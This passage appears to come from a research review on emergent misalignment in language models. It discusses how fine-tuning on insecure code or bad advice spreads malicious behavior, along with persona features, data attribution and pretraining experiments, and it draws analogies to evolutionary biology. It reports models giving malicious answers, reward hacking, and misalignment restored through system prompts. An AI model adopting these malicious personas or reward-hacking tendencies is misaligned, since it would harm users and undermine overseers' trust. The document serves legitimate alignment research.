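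Deleting the documents after training therefore has no effect, and developers have to change the model itself. Hahm and colleagues trained their models to be less likely to give answers showing B, then fine-tuned them on A. B then appeared in 0% of answers, while A still appeared in at least 98%. This worked because the researchers already knew which behavior to suppress.

### Testing the explanation by changing the data

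The data-structure explanation predicts that a shift will disappear if the two behaviors or surface features no longer occur together in the training data. Researchers can test this by retraining the same starting model on the changed data with the same objective. If the model still learns the intended behavior but the shift disappears, the co-occurrence was necessary for the shift. If the shift remains, the objective may have favored both behaviors, or an earlier stage of training may already have linked them in the parameters.

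The test is fairly easy when the suspected cause is an accidental feature of the fine-tuning data, such as answer length or format. Researchers could match the lengths of the safe and risky answers. To control for format, they could present half of the good advice and half of the bad advice as conversation and the rest as code, so that format no longer indicates which answers are bad. They should also test the model in both formats, since a shift that seems to have disappeared in one may still appear in the other.

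Removing examples is easier than rewriting them but often less informative. Paulo and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each example of bad career advice contributed to broad misalignment in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. Training on all the data produced a misalignment rate of about 45%. Removing the 20% of examples with the greatest estimated influence reduced the rate to about 40%, while removing the 20% with the least increased it to almost 55%. Removing a random 20% made little difference. The examples had unequal effects, but no small group was responsible for the misalignment. Training on a random 5% of the data produced about as much misalignment as training on the full set. If the cause is a feature that nearly all the examples share, researchers would have to rewrite the examples to test it.

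A change to the data can also affect how well a model learns the intended behavior. When Paulo and colleagues trained on only the 20% of examples with the least influence, bad answers within the training subject fell from about 95% to just under 80%, so some of the reduction in broad misalignment probably came from weaker learning of the task. A fair test would compare models that have learned the task equally well.

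The test is much harder when the suspected association comes from pretraining, because researchers would have to remove it from an enormous body of text and train a new model. The experiments with Ducky also suggest that removing every document that pairs two behaviors might not be enough, because a third behavior could still connect them. For example, rubber-duck explanations could still lead to whisky through a third behavior, discouraging friendships, unless researchers also broke one of the links to that behavior.

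Small models allow a partial version of the test. Askin and colleagues pretrained a GPT-2-sized model on an artificial language in which every task had two valid kinds of answer, one of which they arbitrarily labeled misaligned. They varied the share of pretraining examples with misaligned answers from 32.5% to 100%, then fine-tuned the model to give misaligned answers on one task in one domain. For the easiest task, the spread to other domains stayed between 15% and 18%. For the hardest, it rose from about 7% to 15%. Pretraining data therefore affected how far misalignment spread, but mainly for a task the model had not learned well. The experiment varied how common misaligned answers were and did not isolate the effect of which behaviors occurred together.

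*Latent Taxonomies* (2026) uses a design that could isolate the effect of behaviors co-occurring in the data. It adds statements about invented entities, written with made-up words, to ordinary pretraining text. The statements make up only about 2% to 4% of the tokens, and because the words are new, researchers control which entities have which properties. To study behaviors, they could give two behaviors to the same invented characters in one pretraining run and to different characters in another, mentioning each behavior equally often in both. They would then fine-tune both models on one of the behaviors. If the other behavior emerged equally often in both models, its co-occurrence with the trained behavior could not be the reason.

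## Whether one stage's adaptation is the next stage's constraint

The three explanations may describe different points in the history of a single link between behaviors. The argument has four premises:

1. Human text contains characters whose traits go together. An author who writes malicious code, for example, is more likely than others to give malicious advice.
2. A model predicts such text better if it represents those traits jointly.
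3. A joint representation makes the gradients of the two behaviors overlap.
4. Fine-tuning on one trait therefore moves the others.

If this is right, the link begins as a structure in the data, pretraining favors it because it improves prediction, and it then constrains fine-tuning. A model with this link predicts malicious advice after malicious code and good advice after good code. Both predictions lower the loss, so pretraining favors the link rather than malice itself.

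### From characters in text to overlapping gradients

The claim about text is the easiest to accept, at least for fiction, where people's ratings of characters show strong correlations between traits. The benefit for prediction follows from arithmetic. Suppose half the writers in a body of text are malicious. Malicious writers produce malicious code 90% of the time and malicious advice 90% of the time, while everyone else produces each 10% of the time. A model that treats the behaviors separately always gives malicious advice a probability of 50%. A model that uses the correlation raises this to 82% after malicious code and lowers it to 18% after good code, which cuts its average loss on that prediction from 0.69 to 0.47.

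Pretrained models seem to form representations of such traits that can also influence a finished chat model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took the direction associated with "evil" from successive checkpoints of a base model's pretraining and added it to the activations of a finished chat model, a version of Olmo-3-7B. The direction from the checkpoint at 210 billion tokens raised a judge's score for evil by 2.8 points, which was not statistically significant. From 2.9 trillion tokens onward, the effect was always significant. It peaked at 19.9 points after 6 trillion tokens and had fallen to 7.0 by 13.1 trillion. These results don't establish that the representation forms because traits occur together.

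Whether a joint representation makes gradients overlap depends on what else the model can change. Consider a model that treats its assistant as malicious with probability v = 0.01 and as decent otherwise. A malicious assistant writes insecure code 90% of the time and a decent one does so with probability q, so the model writes it with probability

P(code) = 0.9v + q(1 − v)

Malicious advice follows the same formula with a separate q, which for simplicity has the same value. Training on insecure code can raise v, which also makes malicious advice more common, or it can raise the q for code, which affects only code. If the model stores v and q as log-odds, the gradient has the components

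(0.9 − q) v(1 − v) for v, and q(1 − q)(1 − v) for q

If decent assistants often write insecure code by mistake (q = 0.1), training mostly changes q, and the normalized overlap between code and advice is only about 0.01. If they almost never do (q = 0.001), training mostly changes v, and the overlap is about 0.99. If the user has asked for insecure code, decent assistants write it as often as malicious ones, so the gradient for v is zero and the overlap disappears, as in the educational control and inoculation prompting.

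A joint representation produces a strong constraint only if the trained behavior is rare among decent characters. This may partly explain why insecure code, which honest programmers often write, tends to be a weaker trigger than bad advice. Wang and colleagues found the same difference in GPT-4o but attributed it to how they generated the data.

A model could also represent the link between malicious code and malicious advice without any overlap of this kind. It might predict malicious advice only when malicious code appears earlier in the same document. Training it to write such code in response to ordinary requests would then have no effect on its advice in a new conversation.

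The evidence on this step is indirect. Askin and colleagues found in artificial-language experiments that misalignment spread further across domains on tasks the model had learned well. They suggest that the model performs a well-learned task with computations that all domains share. On the hardest task, misalignment also spread further after more misaligned pretraining. The rate in other domains rose from 20% to 37% of the rate in the trained domain, so the wider spread was not just a stronger effect in the trained domain. We would expect this if pretraining had increased the overlap, but they did not measure gradients.

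Better evidence supports the claim that fine-tuning on a trait in one setting changes it in others. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) fine-tuned models from several families on answers that expressed a persona, meaning a character with a stable set of traits. It compared how often the persona appeared inside and outside the training domain. After a standard transformation, the two rates often fell along a straight line. A single quantity like v would produce this pattern, but so would any general tendency for stronger training to have wider effects.

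### How selection builds genetic correlations

Biologists have a theory of how past selection constrains later evolution. On the standard view, when selection keeps favoring certain combinations of traits, it changes how common different pleiotropic genes (genes that affect more than one trait) are, until the genetic correlations resemble the favored combinations. Pavličev and Cheverud (2015), in *Constraints Evolve*, add that pleiotropy itself can change, because a gene's effects depend on the animal's other genes and on its environment.

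Populations can contain the variation that selection would need to strengthen or weaken pleiotropy. In corn, a mutation called *opaque-2* doubled the lysine in the kernels but also made them soft and vulnerable to insects. Breeders added other genes that suppressed these side effects, producing lines with hard kernels and high lysine. In the butterfly *Bicyclus anynana*, a second gene determines whether a mutation that affects the eyespots changes both pairs of wings or only the forewings.

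Two traits are enough to show how selection could strengthen it. Let each trait depend on its own gene and, through a regulatory link of strength b, on the other trait's gene:

z₁ = g₁ + b g₂

z₂ = g₂ + b g₁

Suppose the environment alternates between favoring high values of both traits and low values of both. Once the genes have begun to adapt to the current environment, a mutation that increases b moves both traits closer to their targets. This is true in either environment, so b can keep growing while the genes change back and forth. The same mutation is harmful just after each switch, because the genes still suit the old environment. So b grows only if each environment lasts long enough.

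If b reaches 0.5 and the two genes vary independently with equal variance, the traits have a genetic correlation of 0.8. The population then has nine times as much genetic variance for changing the traits together as for changing them in opposite directions. If a new environment favors a high value of one trait and a low value of the other, the population will adapt slowly because earlier selection linked the traits.

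Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, simulated this process with larger gene networks. Each simulated organism had a set of starting gene activities and a table of how strongly the genes regulated one another. The simulation ran as follows:

1. The network turned the starting activities into an adult pattern, which the researchers drew as an insect with or without parts such as antennae, forewings and a tail.
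2. An organism's fitness depended on how closely its adult pattern matched a target.
3. After a fixed number of generations, the target switched to another of three patterns. These came from a family of eight that combined the same parts in different ways.
4. After many switches, the researchers kept the evolved regulatory table, replaced the starting activities with random ones, and recorded which adults developed.

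Before evolution, every possible pattern was equally likely. Afterward, the networks tended to produce patterns that selection had favored in the past, as long as the targets had switched at a suitable rate. When the environment was noisy or regulatory links reduced fitness, the networks also produced members of the family that had never been targets. In machine learning, noise and penalties on large weights likewise help a model generalize beyond its training examples.

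The researchers built the shared structure into the targets, so the simulation shows that selection can create useful correlations but does not show how often it does. Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Connectionism*, point out that evolved development could just as easily hinder later adaptation as help it, since selection cannot favor a trait for benefits that do not yet exist.

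Pretraining can produce the same link between traits more directly. In the two-trait example, selection favors the link only because it happens to speed up adaptation. In pretraining, the link lowers the loss whenever one trait helps predict another, which presumably happens constantly in ordinary text.

### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the best-developed version of the argument in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would respond to the request as the example does. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character.

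The idea also applies to behavior that isn't malicious. In one experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds began to say that the United States has 38 states. The two subjects are unrelated, but a nineteenth-century author might give both answers. In another experiment, a model was trained on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to act as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. A theory based only on a loss of safety training would not predict either result.

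Marks and colleagues don't claim that personas explain everything an assistant does. They also note that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features that later training creates. If so, researchers would find the carried-over features more often and overestimate how much of the Assistant comes from pretraining.

### The misaligned persona feature

Wang's group at OpenAI looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many separate features, on activations from pretraining text. They compared the activity of its 2.1 million features on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice, and selected 1,000 features with large increases. They then added each of these to the model's activations and identified the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

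The "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect of the ten. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them better behaved. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), subtraction almost completely suppressed misalignment in the insecure-code model but not in one trained on bad legal information.

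The search selected features for their effect on misalignment, so the steering results are less surprising than they seem. The feature's response to ordinary text is more informative because the search did not select for it. That response was strongest for quotations from morally questionable characters, including a Nazi war criminal and a villain in fan fiction. The phrase "bad boy persona" also sometimes appeared in the written reasoning of reasoning models that had been rewarded for bad answers. But an autoencoder trained on pretraining text can only find features that were already there, so this method could not have detected a mechanism that fine-tuning had built from scratch.

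The change was also easy to reverse. Training the insecure-code model for 30 steps on 120 examples of secure code reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0%. This fits the idea that fine-tuning changes how strongly the model expresses an existing character. But the character may remain even when the rate on standard questions is 0%, since Dubiński's group brought misalignment back in apparently aligned models by changing the system prompt.

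In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to trace similar features to their source. They found features that controlled misalignment in four open models. Steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the features and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers derived from the same content did.

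This result is consistent with the persona selection model, since a story about a villain is not evidence that the Assistant is a villain. But the result also means that text can activate a persona feature without changing the Assistant, and it does not establish whether those documents created the feature.

How directly the training data portrays a character may matter too. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found that training on answers written in an evil character's voice caused strong misalignment in a Llama and a Qwen model, while training on incorrect advice caused almost none. The second finding conflicts with many of the results described earlier, so the size of the contrast probably depends on the dataset. As the previous section described, Li and colleagues found that misalignment after fine-tuning was concentrated on prompts resembling the training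 data, which is evidence against the model switching completely to one evil character.

### Persona-model collapse

Fine-tuning might also damage a model's ability to represent any character. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, call this persona-model collapse. They asked models from four families to play 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants. As each character, the models answered 30 questions about moral values ten times each, on a scale from 0 to 5.

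The models gave more extreme answers after training on insecure code. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code, and 73% after training on insecure code. The same character also answered the same question less consistently. An index of consistency fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code, so most of the loss comes from fine-tuning in general. The models did about as well as before on a test of general knowledge, so they had not become worse at everything.

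Costa and Vicente also examined activations in a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. After fine-tuning, the effective number of dimensions along which characters varied in the final layer was 10.5% lower than in the original model. Moving every character the same distance toward malice would not have reduced this number, because the differences between characters would have stayed the same. The drop exceeded the change produced by secure code by about 7 percentage points in that layer, but by only half a point on average across all 94 layers. The result is suggestive at best because it comes from one training run for each kind of code.

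Another comparison is harder to explain as a complete switch of character. The original models gave care and fairness low ratings when they played toxic characters, but most of the insecure-code models rated both highly when answering without a role. The insecure-code models also give openly malicious answers to other questions, so it is less convincing to explain their ratings as those of a manipulative character pretending to value fairness.

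Damage alone doesn't easily explain why the answers are malicious rather than merely confused, so both processes may occur. If damage causes much of the effect, the shift is still a constraint in the sense that the behaviors share parameters, but the links learned from human text explain less of it. Costa and Vicente suggest testing this by fine-tuning on harmful data while penalizing changes in how the model plays its other characters. If the Assistant still became malicious, emergent misalignment would not require collapse.

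### Changing the pretraining text

The most direct way to test the role of pretraining is to change the pretraining text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. They left the text unchanged for one model and removed most discussion of AI for another. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved well for one model and badly for the other. They then gave each model scenarios with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action.

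| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, topics the documents covered | Misaligned choices, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect that extended to new topics and survived later training. After that training, when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on these documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on unchanged text. The documents about misaligned AI had a smaller effect before later training, and afterward the model trained on them was better aligned than the one trained on unchanged text. Later training can therefore change the effects of pretraining text.

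Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned all four models on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and every one became emergently misaligned. No version of the pretraining text gave consistent protection. But the versions differed in how well AI characters behaved, not in which traits went together, so this result may not count against the idea that pretraining creates the link. A model can still learn from text full of admirable AI systems that an assistant with one bad trait is likely to have others.

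A more relevant experiment, described in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), changed the link itself. MacDiarmid's group trained a model on documents that broke the association between reward hacking and bad behavior, and emergent misalignment disappeared. Together with Hahm and colleagues' results with invented characters, this is good evidence that documents can create or remove a link that later training exposes.

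The order of training may matter even when the text is the same. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person reflections on values into about 10% of pretraining documents. They trained one 3-billion-parameter model on the reflections throughout pretraining and another on the same reflections only at the end. After identical later training, the first model chose the risky option in moral dilemmas about 19 percentage points less often. The gap was only about 4 points in smaller models trained on less text.

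This advantage depended on later training that matched the style of the reflections. When the later training used ordinary chat data, the values learned in pretraining had much less influence on the model's responses to the dilemmas. The researchers call the missing step "persona binding", in which the model connects the character it learned in pretraining with the assistant it later becomes.

Tice and colleagues reached a different conclusion about timing. Among the finished models they compared, misalignment was 13.2% when the documents about good AI appeared throughout training and 15.2% when they appeared only in the last 1%. The studies used different documents and tests, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. If Minder's result holds up, a model's history has effects that can't be inferred from its total training data or its objective.

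### Whether a stage-relative distinction explains anything

A critic could object that this argument makes the distinction meaningless. If the same link is an adaptation in pretraining and a constraint in fine-tuning, researchers can apply either label to any correlated shift by choosing a suitable stage.

The objection holds against the bare claim that a shift "is adaptive". It is weaker when claims specify the stage and the objective, because each claim then predicts what will happen when researchers change one thing.

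| Claim | Experiment | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The traits are linked because they occur together in the pretraining text | Pretrain on text that gives the traits to different characters, mentioning each trait as often as before | Fine-tuning on one trait no longer brings out the other |
| Pretraining favored the link because it improved prediction | Keep the sentences but split the documents so that one trait never helps predict the other | The link weakens |
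| The link constrains fine-tuning | Fine-tune a model that lacks the link on the same data | The model learns the trained behavior without the other |
| Fine-tuning itself favored both traits | Stop rewarding the second trait and keep the starting model | The second trait stops increasing |

In Hahm and colleagues' experiment, the preference for acacias depended on the earlier documents and not on any reward in fine-tuning. This supports the third claim and counts against the fourth.

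Identifying the stage at which a correlation arose can also settle disagreements. Ibrahim and colleagues suggested that the link between warmth and error came either from human conversation or from raters who preferred warm answers. A model should already show the link after pretraining if it came from conversation, but only after training on the raters' judgments if it came from them. Researchers could test this by comparing saved checkpoints from before and after that training, without retraining the model.

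The reply is much weaker when the claim concerns pretraining, because researchers can rarely repeat it. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 H100 hours, and they could not repeat any condition with a different random seed. Comparing two versions of the text with three seeds each would take 120,000 hours, even for models far smaller than the ones most people use. Without such experiments, researchers can always attribute an unexplained shift to something in the pretraining text.

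Training an already pretrained model on additional documents, as Hahm's group did, takes less compute than pretraining a new one, but it tests something slightly different. A link that builds up slowly from scattered examples during pretraining may differ in strength from one added afterward, or involve different parameters.

### Tinbergen's four questions

As with animals, some of the apparent conflict between adaptive and constraint explanations disappears once we ask what each is meant to explain. Tinbergen's full scheme separates four questions about any behavior: what mechanism produces it, how it develops during an animal's life, what function it serves, and how it evolved. In 2019, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues applied the same questions to machine behavior.

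When a model becomes malicious after training on insecure code, gradient overlap between the two behaviors explains the link by its mechanism. The claim that representing them jointly improves prediction explains it by its function under the pretraining objective. Both explanations can be true. We need the functional one to understand why the network has the overlap, and the mechanistic one to calculate how far a given fine-tune would shift the malicious behavior.

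The explanations do compete when they answer the same question about the same stage. If the question is why malicious advice increased during one fine-tuning run, direct pressure from the training examples and indirect change through shared parameters are rival answers, or at least each accounts for a part of the increase that the other doesn't. The unscored-prompts argument favors shared parameters in that case, regardless of what pretraining rewarded.

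Tinbergen's distinction between development and evolution fits models less well than it fits animals. What an animal learns does not pass into its genes, so biologists can usually keep its development separate from its ancestry. But a fine-tuned model starts with every parameter that its base model learned. Pretraining is therefore part of the base model's development, but closer to a shared ancestry for the many models fine-tuned from it.
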